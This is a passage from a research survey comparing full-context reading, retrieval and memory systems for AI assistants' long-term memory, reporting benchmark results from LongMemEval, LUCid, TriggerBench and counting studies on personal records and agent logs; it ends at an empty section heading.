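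The search returned an average of 78.9% of the evidence for the 34 questions that name a person, project, event or object, and 75.5% for the 49 about the context of a conversation, such as a request or an agreement. It returned an average of 34.5% for the 17 aggregate questions, which are about tendencies, roles, lasting activities or changes of mood. For eight of those, it returned none of the main evidence.

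These figures measure the share of the evidence that was found, so they are closer to r than to r^m. They show that each entry a global question needs is also harder to find, as with Tomasz's ten novels, which makes finding all of them less likely still. If two chunks are found independently, the chance of finding both is about 62 percent at r = 0.789 and 12 percent at r = 0.345.

The aggregate figure comes from only seventeen questions, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.55. That is still below the interval for questions that name something, 0.65 to 0.91. Hattori chose the search settings from 126 combinations by their results on these same questions, so all three figures are somewhat optimistic. Hattori also judged only 910 candidate chunks and treated all others as irrelevant, so some evidence for the broad questions probably went unmarked. The study did not have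 a model answer the questions or test full context.

Returning more chunks only partly helped. With a slightly different search, the top five chunks contained no main evidence for nine of the 17 aggregate questions. The top 20 contained some for four of those nine.

### The average price of 50 meals

A small gap in the evidence can change the answer to a question about an average. *User as Code* (Bojie Li, June 2026) describes an invented user with records of 50 meals, each with a date, a restaurant and a price. When asked for the average cost of the user's meals in 2024, a system should answer 48.2 dollars.

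Li tested two systems that search. MemMachine keeps conversations word for word and retrieves the sentences closest to the question, along with their neighbours. It returned 46 of the 50 records, and the model answered 46.85. If all 50 meals fell in 2024 and the model averaged the 46 correctly, the four missing meals must have averaged about 64 dollars. An evidence recall of 92 percent would be excellent for almost any local question, but here it led to a plausible wrong answer that the user has no way to detect. Mem0, a memory system that stores short extracted facts, returned a single record, and the model declined to answer, which at least did not mislead the user.

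The errors can be much larger. For another set of 500 records, the user asks how many Italian meals they have had, and the correct answer is 56. The model answered 18 with MemMachine, which returned 91 records, and 0 with Mem0.

Full context solves the search problem, since all 50 meals are in the prompt, but the model still has to pick out the right ones and add up their prices while it writes its answer. Language models are unreliable at long sums and counts. A third approach uses ordinary software to select the meals and add up the prices.

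### Running code over records

A computer can count 37 swims without error if each swim is a record with fixed fields. Suppose Tomasz's assistant kept such records. To answer his question, the model would only have to write one line of the programming language Python, and the software would run it:

```python
sum(1 for e in entries if e.activity == "swim" and e.date.year == 2025)
```

The model specifies what to count, and the program checks every entry, so no top-k limit applies and adding entries does not make the sum less reliable.

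In Li's system, User as Code, a model adds the facts it finds in each conversation to a list, converting expressions such as "yesterday" into dates and never deleting anything. From time to time, a model rewrites the whole list as Python objects with fields such as dates, prices and places. To answer a question, the model can write a program, run it and correct it. For the question about the meals, its first program filtered on a field that did not exist and printed nothing. The model then looked at one of the records, removed the filter and got 48.2.

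Li compared five methods on 100 questions about trips, meals, workouts, purchases and six other kinds of record. The questions asked for counts, sums, averages, comparisons between periods and similar results, and each set had 20 to 500 records. Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the answers, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

| Method (percent correct) | 20 records | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | All |
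|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, with code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| User as Code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 99 |
| Full context, no code | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 94 |
| MemMachine | 100 | 55 | 20 | 15 | 25 | 43 |
| Mem0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 6 |

MemMachine's scores fit the argument about missing evidence well. It scored perfectly when the search could return all 20 records, and its score dropped sharply once the search could no longer return every record. Full context without code did well throughout. Li says it got worse beyond 100 records, but there were only 20 questions at each size, so a score of 90 means two wrong answers, and it also got two wrong at 50 records. The test shows that Gemini 3 Flash sometimes miscounts, but it is too small to show that it miscounts more on longer lists.

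The top two rows are practically the same, so as long as the model could run code, it made almost no difference to accuracy whether its prompt held the raw records or Li's Python objects. Code can therefore be used with full context as well as in place of it. With 500 records, Li's method cost less in total from the third question on. Writing the objects cost about 10 cents once, and each question then cost 0.14 cents, while full context with code cost 3.8 cents per question.

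The scores probably overstate how well code would work in a real assistant. The records were already clean and structured, so the test skipped the hardest part, turning what a person writes into records. Li examined that step separately on five long conversations and found that it lost only 18 of 10,273 facts. However, the software accepts only 500,000 characters of facts at a time, so beyond about 100 conversations it cuts off the end of the list without warning. A user with three years of history would probably exceed this limit, and the program would then correctly count an incomplete list.

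Mem0's 6 percent also makes memory systems look worse than they are. On LoCoMo, a standard test with questions about long conversations, Mem0 scored 29 percent in Li's set-up, compared with 66 to 68 percent in its makers' paper. Li traced part of the difference to the choice of answering model and search software.

Code helped very little with ordinary questions such as who repaired the boiler, where the assistant still has to find the entry. On LoCoMo, User as Code scored 78.8 percent, about the same as full context at 79.8. When Li removed the Python objects from the prompt on half of the questions, the score fell by only 1.3 points. Removing the search over the list of facts lowered the score by 9.3 points, and removing the search over the original conversations lowered it by 7.3.

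### Counting events in agents' logs

*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), an October paper from Huawei, tests counting in a more controlled way on a different kind of history, the logs of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a model takes actions one after another, such as opening a file or moving an object in a simulated house, and its log records every step. The test has 645 questions about 66 logs, 30 from simulated homes and 36 from software work. Most are about how often something happened or which event was first, last or most frequent. A script computed the correct answers directly from the logs, so no model could introduce errors into them.

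The TallyMem system turns the log into a table with one row per step. When a question arrives, a model writes down which steps to consider, what counts as an event, and what to do with the events, such as count or list them. A program carries out these instructions over the whole table and adds the result, with the numbers of the steps it used, to the original text that the answering model reads. With Qwen3-32B, TallyMem answered 93.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 82.8 percent without the table and program, and 49.3 percent with the full context instead.

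Both of the lower figures are somewhat misleading. The version without the program had a simple built-in counter that switched on when a question contained the words "how many times". On full-length household logs, it answered all of those questions correctly. When Yang and colleagues asked for the same count with "how often", its accuracy fell to 47 percent on the household logs and 8 percent on the software logs. TallyMem scored 97 percent or better with either wording.

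Full context did so badly mainly because the logs were too long. None of the software logs fitted in the space available, so the researchers cut out the middle. The fair test of counting uses the 20 household logs where the model's input included every step it had to count. On these, Qwen3-32B got all 20 counts right when there were 14 events on average, but 17 when there were 27 and 16 when there were 53. Only the stretch of log to be counted grew, while the logs and the wording stayed the same, so this is better evidence than Li's table that counting gets harder as the number of events rises. The drop is only four answers, though, and the smaller Qwen3-8B declined less, from 19 right to 18.

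Even with TallyMem's correct count in its prompt, Qwen3-8B got only 15 of the 20 longest cases right, because in the other five it recounted the steps itself and used its own total.

Once a program does the counting, most of the remaining mistakes come from the instructions it receives. Yang and colleagues examined 148 TallyMem answers that were marked wrong on another set of questions, about agents' logs. The program caused none of the errors. In 51 cases, the model had misstated what to count. For example, an instruction to count actions on "drawer 1" also matched "drawer 10". Another 42 answers were right, and the error was in the reference answer or the judge's decision.

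The benefit also shrinks when few questions call for counting. On AMA-Bench, a general set of 2,496 questions about agents' logs, TallyMem raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 69.8 to 71.1 percent. On histories of changes to software projects, TallyMem scored 49.0 percent overall, against 39.2 for full context. But on the counting questions in that set, full context was slightly ahead, at 52.5 percent to 47.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

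All of this concerns agents' logs rather than people's lives. An agent's log has one line per action in a fixed format, so a program can find every opened drawer. Tomasz writes "forty lengths before work" on one day, which is a swim although he never uses the word, and "pool shut again" on another, which mentions the pool but records no swim. Before a program can count his swims, a model has to classify every entry correctly as a swim or not. Neither Li nor Yang and colleagues measured how accurate counts are when they come from a person's own notes.

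## One memory test, opposite results: LongMemEval

Most researchers who compare reading a whole history with searching it use a general test called LongMemEval, and their results conflict. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 22.2 percent accuracy with full context and 78.0 percent with raw-history retrieval. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) reports 82.4 percent with full context and 49.0 percent with the memory system Mem0. Both teams used the same questions and histories, and their papers came out seven months apart.

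### The questions and the histories

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 questions about invented users for *LongMemEval* and gave each question its own history. In LongMemEval-S, the version most researchers use, each history has about 50 chats with an assistant, or about 115,000 tokens by Wu and colleagues' count. Counts vary by tokenizer, and Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit got an average of 101,600.

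The team had a language model write short biographical passages on subjects such as the user's job. Human experts turned these into questions and split each answer into one or more facts. A model then played both sides of a chat in which the user mentions one of the facts in passing. For example, a user might mention buying a car while asking for help with car insurance. The experts checked and edited these chats, and software placed them at random among unrelated ones, some simulated and some from public collections.

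| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something the user said in one chat | 64 | How long is my commute? |
| Something the assistant said in one chat | 56 | Which restaurant in Rome did you suggest for a romantic dinner? |
| A preference | 30 | Which accessories would suit my photography setup? (The user owns a Sony camera.) |
| Several chats combined | 121 | How many musical instruments do I own? |
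| A fact that changed | 72 | Where was my latest family trip? (Paris, after an earlier one to Hawaii.) |
| Dates and durations | 127 | How many months ago did I last visit a museum with a friend? |
| No answer in the history | 30 | How many fish are in my 30-gallon tank? (The user never mentioned one.) |

Nearly all of these questions are local. No answer depends on more than six chats, so a search that returns ten entries usually has room for all the evidence, but it would not have room for Tomasz's 37 swims. A method can therefore do well on LongMemEval and still fail at summaries, large counts and judgements of taste.

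In 2024, Wu and colleagues compared full histories with an oracle condition, in which the model received only the chats that contained the evidence. GPT-4o got 87.0 percent right from the evidence alone and 60.6 percent from the full history. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, below the 45.4 percent that the much smaller 8B version got on the full history. The researchers concluded that long-context models needed a proper memory mechanism, but the memory products of the time also did badly. On 97 of the questions, with histories cut to three to six chats, GPT-4o got 92 percent right by reading everything. ChatGPT, using the same model with its own memory feature, got 58 percent, partly because it overwrote important facts as the chats went on.

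### From 22 to 89 percent with the full history

Other researchers have since run LongMemEval-S with many models. *Chain-of-Memory* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Qwen3-4B scores below come from *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026), and those for Qwen-3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash come from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The GLM-4-9B scores come from *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026), and the score for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a ByteDance model, comes from *Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026). Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-mini. The judges differed between studies, so scores in the same row are easier to compare than scores in different rows.

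| Model that writes the answers (percent correct) | Full context | Raw-history retrieval | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.2 | 78.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 52.6 | 39.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | 38.0 | 44.2 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.2 | – | – |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 55.0 | – | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.2 | 66.0 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8 | 64.2 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6 | – | 59.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.2 | – | – |
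| GPT-5-mini | 82.4 | – | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2 | – | – |

The full-context scores span 67 points, while the Mem0 scores span only 20. Retrieval leaves the model a few thousand tokens to read, so the score depends much less on how well the model handles length. Mem0 clearly beat full context only with the two weakest readers. Raw-history retrieval beat full context with all five models that have both scores, but none of those five got more than 56 percent right with the full history. Neither team tested raw-history retrieval with GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handled long histories best, so the most useful comparison is missing.

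Xu and colleagues also tested the two smaller models with only the evidence, and GPT-4o-mini answered 80.2 percent of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 81.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than both while reading about 120,000 tokens per question, so even a perfect search would not have brought the smaller models up to its score.

However, a model's general strength does not explain every result in the column. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family and are about the same size, though Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. It scored 12 points higher than Qwen3-32B with retrieval, but 33 points lower with full context.

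Truncation may account for some of this. Zhou and colleagues dropped the oldest text from histories longer than 100,000 tokens. Their full-context runs averaged 95,700 tokens per question. Qin and Lu, using a related model, counted about 106,000 for the complete histories, so roughly a tenth of the average history was missing. If the evidence is equally likely to be anywhere, a question that depends on two chats loses at least one of them about 19 percent of the time. Truncation probably caused some wrong answers, but far too few to explain the 56-point gap between full context and retrieval. Qin and Lu also got only 27.0 percent with prompts that fit easily in their model's window.

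The prompt may have hurt the full-context results more. Zhou and colleagues' retrieval prompt puts the question before the retrieved text. If they used the same layout for full context, nearly 100,000 tokens separated the question from the answer. Repeating the question at the end might have helped, as it did in the tests with mathematics problems.

Written reasoning may also affect scores. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason at length before they answer, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the table answered without reasoning first, at least in the studies that describe their settings. But GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, and it scored only 48.2 percent.

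Akinrele and colleagues also report a score for Mistral-7B that is hard to believe. The model got 66.4 percent with only the most recent 7,000 tokens of a history, but 19.2 percent with full context, cut to fit a window of 32,000 tokens. Those 7,000 tokens are about 7 percent of a history, too little to contain the answers to two thirds of the questions. The other three models got 7.6 to 16.0 percent from the same text, so the judge probably marked Mistral's answers incorrectly.

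The reading model predicts which method does better more reliably than the type of question does. In *ZenBrain* (2026), full context scored 52.2 percent and a memory system that returned five entries scored 47.7. Full context led by 11.1 points on facts that changed and by 6.5 on questions that combine several chats. Xu and colleagues, using GPT-4o-mini, found the opposite on questions that combine several chats, where full context scored 39.9 percent and a search over single turns scored 54.1. The two methods tied on facts that changed.

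### Six memory systems against the original text

Zhou and colleagues tested whether rewriting a history is worthwhile by comparing six published memory systems with a search over the original chats. MemoryBank writes a summary of each chat and also keeps the original exchanges. Mem0, LightMem and SimpleMem extract short facts, A-Mem writes notes and links them to one another, and HyperMem arranges facts under episodes and topics. For the search, the researchers split the original chats in three ways, into single turns, into the user's turns only, and into pairs of a user's turn and the reply. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote the memories and the answers, and GPT-4o mini was the LLM judge.

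In the first round, each memory system kept the search settings of its public version, and the search over original text returned the ten best entries. The team used a second test, BEAM-100K, which has 20 conversations with 20 questions each. It is the short version of a test whose longest histories exceed a million tokens. The last column below shows results for an oracle condition, in which the model received whatever each method had stored about the turns containing the evidence.

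| Method (scores out of 100) | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K | BEAM-100K, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 22.2 | 24.4 | – |
| Original text, single turns | 78.0 | 56.0 | 77.7 |
| Original text, user's turns only | 72.0 | 55.9 | 73.3 |
| Original text, pairs | 63.8 | 53.2 | 77.9 |
| LightMem | 64.0 | 51.5 | 68.5 |
| HyperMem | 61.8 | 40.1 | 55.0 |
| Mem0 | 57.0 | 42.7 | 59.1 |
| MemoryBank | 56.2 | 53.9 | 79.5 |
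| A-Mem | 47.4 | 33.5 | 78.8 |
| SimpleMem | 46.4 | 29.0 | 62.1 |

The best memory system scored 14 points below the best search over original text on LongMemEval-S and about two points below it on BEAM-100K. LightMem took about six minutes of computing time to process one LongMemEval history, and A-Mem took about three and a half hours.

The choice of embedding model had a large effect on search over single turns. With MiniLM, a small model that several of the memory systems use, this search got 63.2 percent, slightly less than LightMem. Changing only the embedding model, to Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, raised the score by 14.8 points to 78.0. A developer who compared LightMem only with the weaker search could have concluded that the memory was worth building. The gain was smaller for the user's turns (6.4 points) and for pairs (1.0), and on BEAM-100K the better embedding model changed no score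 by more than 1.1 points.

The first round was also slightly unfair to some memory systems. A-Mem, SimpleMem and HyperMem have their own answer prompts, which leave out the date of the question, and 127 of the LongMemEval questions are about dates and durations. In the second round, every method used the same prompt. The researchers kept the stored memories fixed and ran each method with eight kinds of search and eight limits on the amount of text, 64 combinations in all. Two of the searches match words and three match embeddings. The other three combine BM25 keyword search with each embedding search, using a formula that depends only on an entry's position *p* in each of the two rankings:

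$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{60+p_{\text{words}}}+\frac{1}{60+p_{\text{meaning}}}$$

Suppose Tomasz's January entry about the pump ranked third by meaning but 400th by words. It would score 0.018, and an entry ranked 40th on both lists would beat it with 0.020, because the formula favours entries that rank fairly well on both.

Four of the limits allowed 3 to 20 entries, and the other four allowed 200 to 2,000 tokens. Across the 64 combinations, raw-history retrieval stayed ahead overall on both tests, and the search over the user's turns did best on average. Some memory systems were competitive when the limit was a few entries. But one entry can be a single sentence or the summary of a whole chat, and much of the advantage they had under entry limits disappeared when every method could supply the same number of tokens.

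For each type of question, Zhou and colleagues also compared the best of the three searches over original text with the best of the six memory systems, using one embedding model and a limit of 1,000 tokens. This favours the memory systems, because the best of six has more room for luck than the best of three. Searching the original text still scored higher on six of the seven LongMemEval types. It led by 9.7 points on questions about facts that changed, 7.8 on the user's own statements, 5.0 on questions that draw on several chats, and less than 4 on the other three. Developers of memory systems usually give changing facts and scattered evidence as the main reasons to build one.

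The exception was questions without an answer. On these, the best memory system led by 6.7 points on LongMemEval-S (only two questions out of 30) and by 15.0 points on BEAM-100K (six out of 40). In the oracle condition, the model got an empty context for such questions and every method scored 100. The mistakes therefore come from passages that look relevant and cause the model to answer, and the winning memory systems probably returned fewer of them.

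Memories were most useful to weak models. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, the best memory system beat raw-history retrieval on LongMemEval-S at all four token limits. With larger models, it did so only at the 200-token limit. On BEAM-100K, raw-history retrieval did better in almost every case.

### Lost in rewriting or missed by the search

The oracle column helps separate losing information from failing to find it. When the model received the right entries, A-Mem and MemoryBank scored about as high as the original text, so they had kept the information. With real searches, even their best scores were 21 to 22 points lower, and the search over single turns had a similar gap. Their main weakness was therefore finding the evidence. However, MemoryBank's oracle score is weak evidence that summaries preserve information, because the system keeps the original exchanges beside them.

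The other four systems scored between 55.0 and 68.5 in the oracle condition, so better search alone cannot bring them level with the original text. Some of the deficit for SimpleMem and HyperMem may come from the test method, because the software could trace their facts only to a window of 20 turns or to a whole chat, and the model therefore also received unrelated facts. Mem0's facts can be traced to a single exchange, so its score of 59.1 is better evidence of lost information.

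Rewriting preserves some kinds of information better than others. In the oracle condition on BEAM-100K, Mem0 scored 85.0 on questions about following the user's preferences, compared with 91.9 for the original text. On facts that changed, it scored 32.5, compared with 72.5. LightMem, which stores only what the user said, scored 43.1 on summaries, compared with 75.5 for the original text. When the researchers left out the assistant's turns, the original text scored 43.0.

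The model that writes the memory also affects the score. Replacing Qwen3-30B-A3B with GPT-4o mini to extract the facts raised Mem0's ordinary score on BEAM-100K from 42.7 to 54.2, but lowered the scores of A-Mem and HyperMem by about five points. No memory system beat the best search over the original text with either model.

### GPT-5-mini and the extracted facts

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared only full context and Mem0. For Mem0, GPT-5-nano extracted the facts, and GPT-5-mini answered from the 20 that best matched the question, about 1,000 tokens in total. The researchers also used LoCoMo and PersonaMem v2, which measures whether answers fit what users have revealed about themselves.

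| Test (percent correct) | Average history, tokens | Mem0 with GPT-5-mini | Full context, GPT-5-mini | Full context, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 16,000 | 57.7 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| PersonaMem v2 | 23,000 | 62.5 | 69.8 | 60.5 |
| LongMemEval-S | 101,600 | 49.0 | 82.4 | 48.2 |

With the same model answering, full context led by 35 points on LoCoMo and 33 on LongMemEval-S, but only by 7 on PersonaMem v2. The researchers attribute the smaller gap to the stable traits and habits that PersonaMem v2 tests, which are easy to store as facts. The preference scores on BEAM-100K fit this explanation. GPT-5-mini judged its own answers, but it wrote them for both methods, so any bias towards its own style should largely cancel out. The last column is less useful for comparing the methods, because a different model wrote those answers. Mem0's two-point lead over GPT-OSS-120B on PersonaMem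 v2 is about a dozen of 589 questions.

Extraction shrank each history to about 2,900 tokens on average, roughly one thirty-fifth of its original length, and the paper gives examples of what was lost. One user asked how many days had passed between visits to two museums. Mem0 had stored an interest in "art-themed day trips" without the dates, and the system answered 0 days instead of 7. Another user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but Mem0 still had two. A third asked about a previous job, and Mem0 had stored a remark about managing interns at a startup but not the job title, marketing specialist. GPT-5-mini answered all three correctly from the full history. The rest of the paper is about cost, where Mem0 becomes cheaper after about ten questions.

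### Why the verdicts differ

In both studies, Mem0 scored at least 20 points below the best method that used the original text. It scored 57.0 percent in Zhou and colleagues' study and 49.0 percent in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's. The results for full context conflict, but the studies tested it with models that differ greatly in how well they handle 100,000 tokens.

Mem0 scored lower with GPT-5-mini than with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is odd because GPT-5-mini is far better at answering questions from long histories. One likely reason is the amount of text, since Zhou and colleagues let Mem0 return 200 facts, or about 7,000 tokens, instead of 20. Another likely reason is how the facts were extracted, as the change of model on BEAM-100K suggests. The number of facts cannot be the whole explanation, because Fan and colleagues got 59.4 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and only 20 entries.

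Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFact*, found more direct evidence that rewriting does harm. They gave Qwen3.5-27B the complete store of each of seven memory systems, which removed search from the comparison. On LoCoMo questions that depend on a single fact, the model did worse with every store than with the original conversation. The test can't separate facts that a system failed to store from facts that it stored in a form the model could not use, but better retrieval would not have fixed either problem.

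Software can add extracted facts to the original chats instead of replacing them. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2024 on a longer version of LongMemEval, with 500 chats per history. Replacing the chats with extracted facts lowered accuracy overall, though it helped on questions that combine several chats. When they kept the original exchanges and added the facts only to the index, to give the search more text to match, GPT-4o's accuracy with ten retrieved entries rose from 67.0 to 72.0 percent.

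Changing the prompt can affect scores about as much as changing the search method. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o exactly the right evidence, its accuracy ranged from 82 to 92 percent, depending on how the evidence was laid out and whether they told the model to take notes before answering. Of 118 wrong answers that Xu and colleagues examined from their own retrieval method, only a quarter occurred because the search had missed the evidence. In the rest, the model had the evidence but most often miscounted or confused the order of events. This seems to contradict the large losses from searching on BEAM-100K, but Xu and colleagues used a different test and a much larger embedding model, and their search returned 20 entries.

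Wang describes two further sources of error from building a test program for this benchmark. An early version kept only the oldest chats in each history, and Wang no longer stands by the 30 percent full-context score from that period. The corrected baseline scored 73.2. A judge with custom instructions was also stricter than the official one, which accepts, for example, a count of days that is off by one.

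### Short contexts with better models

Wang also provides the strongest case for a short context with a capable reader. Engram, Wang's open-source memory system, stores the original chats and the facts from them, with the dates when each fact became true and when something replaced it. With Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, Engram scored 83.6 percent on LongMemEval-S using about 9,600 tokens per question, while full context scored 73.2 percent using about 79,000 tokens. Engram correctly answered 81 questions that full context missed and missed 29 that full context answered correctly, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

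The stored facts, which already resolve which of two statements is current, seem to have helped more than shortening the prompt did. Wang attributes the gain to removing distracting text, but in another run from the same paper, the model got 83.4 percent when the prompt contained the facts followed by the entire history, practically the same as with Engram's short prompt. If the irrelevant chats had been hurting accuracy, putting them back should have lowered the score.

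The short prompt is also a hybrid of up to 28 chat summaries, from a history of about 50 chats, along with extracted facts and two passages of original text. It can therefore cover more than half of the history in condensed form, which a plain top-k search would not do. Wang had tuned the search weights with the same test program, while full context has no such settings. The result comes from a single run with one reading model.

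The results are closer with other recent models. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, full context scored 66.6 percent and StateMem, the memory system of Fan and colleagues, scored 65.6. StateMem did far better on questions about dates and durations, with 62.4 percent against 39.1, but did worse on the other questions overall. Much like Engram, it marks facts as out of date when new ones replace them.

Perfect selection of the relevant chats would still help current models. Huang and colleagues tested two models on LongMemEval-S and LoCoMo, first with the full history and then with only the chats that contained the evidence. With only those chats, accuracy on questions about dates or several chats rose by 4.6 to 17.4 points in every comparison. Their system, ContextFact, stores each fact with its reasons and circumstances and checks the original dialogue to see which statements concern the same person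 or thing. It scored 91.0 percent on LongMemEval-S with Qwen3.5-27B. Memora, the strongest competing system they tested, scored 89.2 percent using about five times as much text.

The newest reading model in these experiments, Qwen 3.8 27B, can run on a local machine in compressed form. With it, the memory system in *MemStrata* (2026) scored 92.6 percent, and Letta, a rival system, scored 87.6 percent. Both systems scored lower with smaller text limits. An earlier version of MemStrata scored 84.0 percent with a limit of about 7,000 tokens, and Letta scored 77.4 percent with a limit of 8,000. The comparison carries a warning about "development exposure", meaning the developers had worked with the test while building their system.

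A mid-sized open model with good search scored in the same range as Gemini 2.5 Pro with the full history, although different judges graded the answers. None of the full-context scores comes from the leading models of late 2026. The highest full-context score is still the 89.2 percent that Xu and colleagues got with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025.

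## Requests for recommendations and advice

Most LongMemEval questions mention the thing the user wants to know about, so a search has something to match. Requests for advice often don't mention it, as with Tomasz's ten novels and the Recommend questions in the me.bot pilot. The entry that should decide which novel Tomasz reads first may be one where he says he now reads only on the tram, ten minutes at a time.

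Matching by meaning can still miss relevant entries. If Tomasz asks for a plan for a week in Thailand, he needs the entry that reads "One peanut biscuit at Ola's wedding and my lips swelled up." It matters for the trip only because many Thai dishes contain peanuts, which neither the entry nor the request mentions.

### When the deciding fact is off topic

Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *LUCid*, built a test from such cases. One request is "Recommend a good workout routine for me." A suitable routine depends on the user's age, which comes up only in an unrelated chat, and only indirectly. One user, for example, shows they are a teenager by saying "in my grade". Answers to other requests depend on the user's country, religion, health, field of work or preferred style of writing.

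The researchers first measured how far earlier tests let a search succeed through resemblance alone. For each request *i*, they computed the average cosine similarity *c*ᵢ between the request and the chats that matter for it. They then computed the similarity *d*ᵢ between the request and one random chat that doesn't matter. The proximity advantage is the share of the *N* requests for which the first number is higher:

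$$\text{PA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i>d_i]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a score of 50 percent means the relevant chats look no closer to the request than a random one. The score is 97.8 percent for LongMemEval, 51.2 percent for the new test, and 22.1 percent for the new test's hard subset of 895 requests about age, country and religion.

The test was designed to produce these low figures. For each of the 1,936 requests, the researchers took a group of chats that reveal the relevant fact and kept the one least similar to the request, or the five least similar if the fact emerges only from several chats. They then added the chats most similar to the request from a pool of about 700 that reveal nothing about the user. Real histories aren't so systematically hard to search, so the test is good evidence of how a search fails but not of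 how often.

In histories of 200 chats, a search that returned whole chats ranked a relevant one in its top ten for 34 percent of all requests. On the hard subset, it did so for 7 of 895 requests, while ten chats picked at random would have included the relevant one for about 45. Changing the embedding model helped only a little. Even when the search returned 50 of the 200 chats, the best of six models found the relevant chat for 33 percent of the hard requests, compared with 25 percent by chance.

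The researchers suspect that the cause is how developers train these models. Contriever, the model in their main experiments, learned to treat two passages from the same document as a match and passages from different documents as a mismatch. This training teaches a model to treat text as relevant when it is on the same subject.

Reordering the results with a language model didn't solve the problem either. Okite and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B 30 chats to rank, always including a relevant one. On the hard subset, it put that chat in the top ten 13 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random order. When they told it to look for facts about the user that would change the answer, however far off topic, the figure rose to 35 percent.

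Putting a user's full history in the context removes the need to search it, but this helped three of the four models tested only slightly. The researchers gave each model everything the user had written in 50 chats, about 9,000 tokens, and an LLM judge checked whether each answer suited the user. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43 percent without the history to 57 percent with it, while GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B gained only two to four points from starting scores of 46 or 47 percent. The models scored this well without the history because cautious general advice suits many users, especially those with a health problem. On requests that depend on the user's country, they were right only about 10 percent of the time without the history.

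The four models scored between 71 and 80 percent with only the relevant chats in the prompt, and about 95 percent with the fact itself stated. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 74 percent with the relevant chats alone to 60 percent with a history of five chats (about 1,000 tokens) and 48 percent with 200 chats (about 37,000 tokens). A prompt of 1,000 tokens is far too short for length to explain the first drop. The model probably failed to recognise a passing remark as important when the chats around it looked more relevant. It ran without written reasoning, which may have made this harder.

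The models did not always give suitable advice even when the prompt included the relevant fact. When it stated that the user was a teenager, they gave suitable film recommendations only 23 to 55 percent of the time, although the rule was strict and a single adult-rated film could make a list unsuitable.

### Facts a model can recall but does not bring up

A model could fail Okite and colleagues' test either by overlooking the fact or by not recognizing that it mattered. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes. In one example, a user mentions a cello in the trunk of a taxi and, much later, after the conversation has moved on, says, "I've arrived." A good assistant would mention the cello without being asked. Psychologists call the ability to remember to do something at the right moment prospective memory.

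GPT-4o correctly answered at least 98 percent of direct questions about the same conversations, such as where the cello was, with up to 100,000 tokens of conversation. Without a question, it gave the reminder more than 90 percent of the time when the prompt contained only the key messages, but less than 40 percent of the time at 100,000 tokens. Since the text was the same in both tests, the model could find the information but often needed a question to prompt it.

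Results for different kinds of reminder fit this explanation. In some of the 1,265 tasks, the user sets a rule early and later proposes something that breaks it. The later message usually repeats words from the rule, and accuracy on these tasks was still about 90 percent at 100,000 tokens. In the tasks about the state of things, deadlines and interrupted work, more than 94 percent of the message pairs shared no content words, and accuracy fell sharply.

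Accuracy also improved when the researchers added a request for a reminder, such as "give me a heads-up if I forget," to the first message without mentioning what would happen later. On tasks about the state of things, GPT-4.1 went from 57 to 100 percent in short conversations and from 32 to 81 percent at 40,000 tokens. People rarely add such phrases, though. Tomasz, for example, wrote about the biscuit because it had spoiled the wedding, and he wasn't thinking about future holidays.

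Full context still did better than search over earlier turns. With GPT-4.1 writing the answers, full context scored 60.0 percent and search scored 51.6 percent on conversations of about 2,500 tokens. At 40,000 tokens, the scores were 45.2 and 38.3 percent. Mem0 (53.2 percent) and A-Mem (41.4 percent) also scored below full context on the short conversations. The only memory system that beat full context was a simplified version of Letta, with 62.3 percent. It always keeps a few important facts in the prompt, so the model has them even when a search would have missed them.

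Newer models miss fewer needed reminders but often give unnecessary ones. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, gave 98 percent of the needed reminders in short conversations and 93 percent at 40,000 tokens when the user's last message didn't also ask for something else. But when an earlier message showed that the user had already dealt with the risk, it correctly gave no reminder only 44 percent of the time in the short conversations. GPT-4o correctly gave no reminder 83 percent of the time, but it gave only 43 percent of the needed reminders.

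### Guidance based on a year of chats

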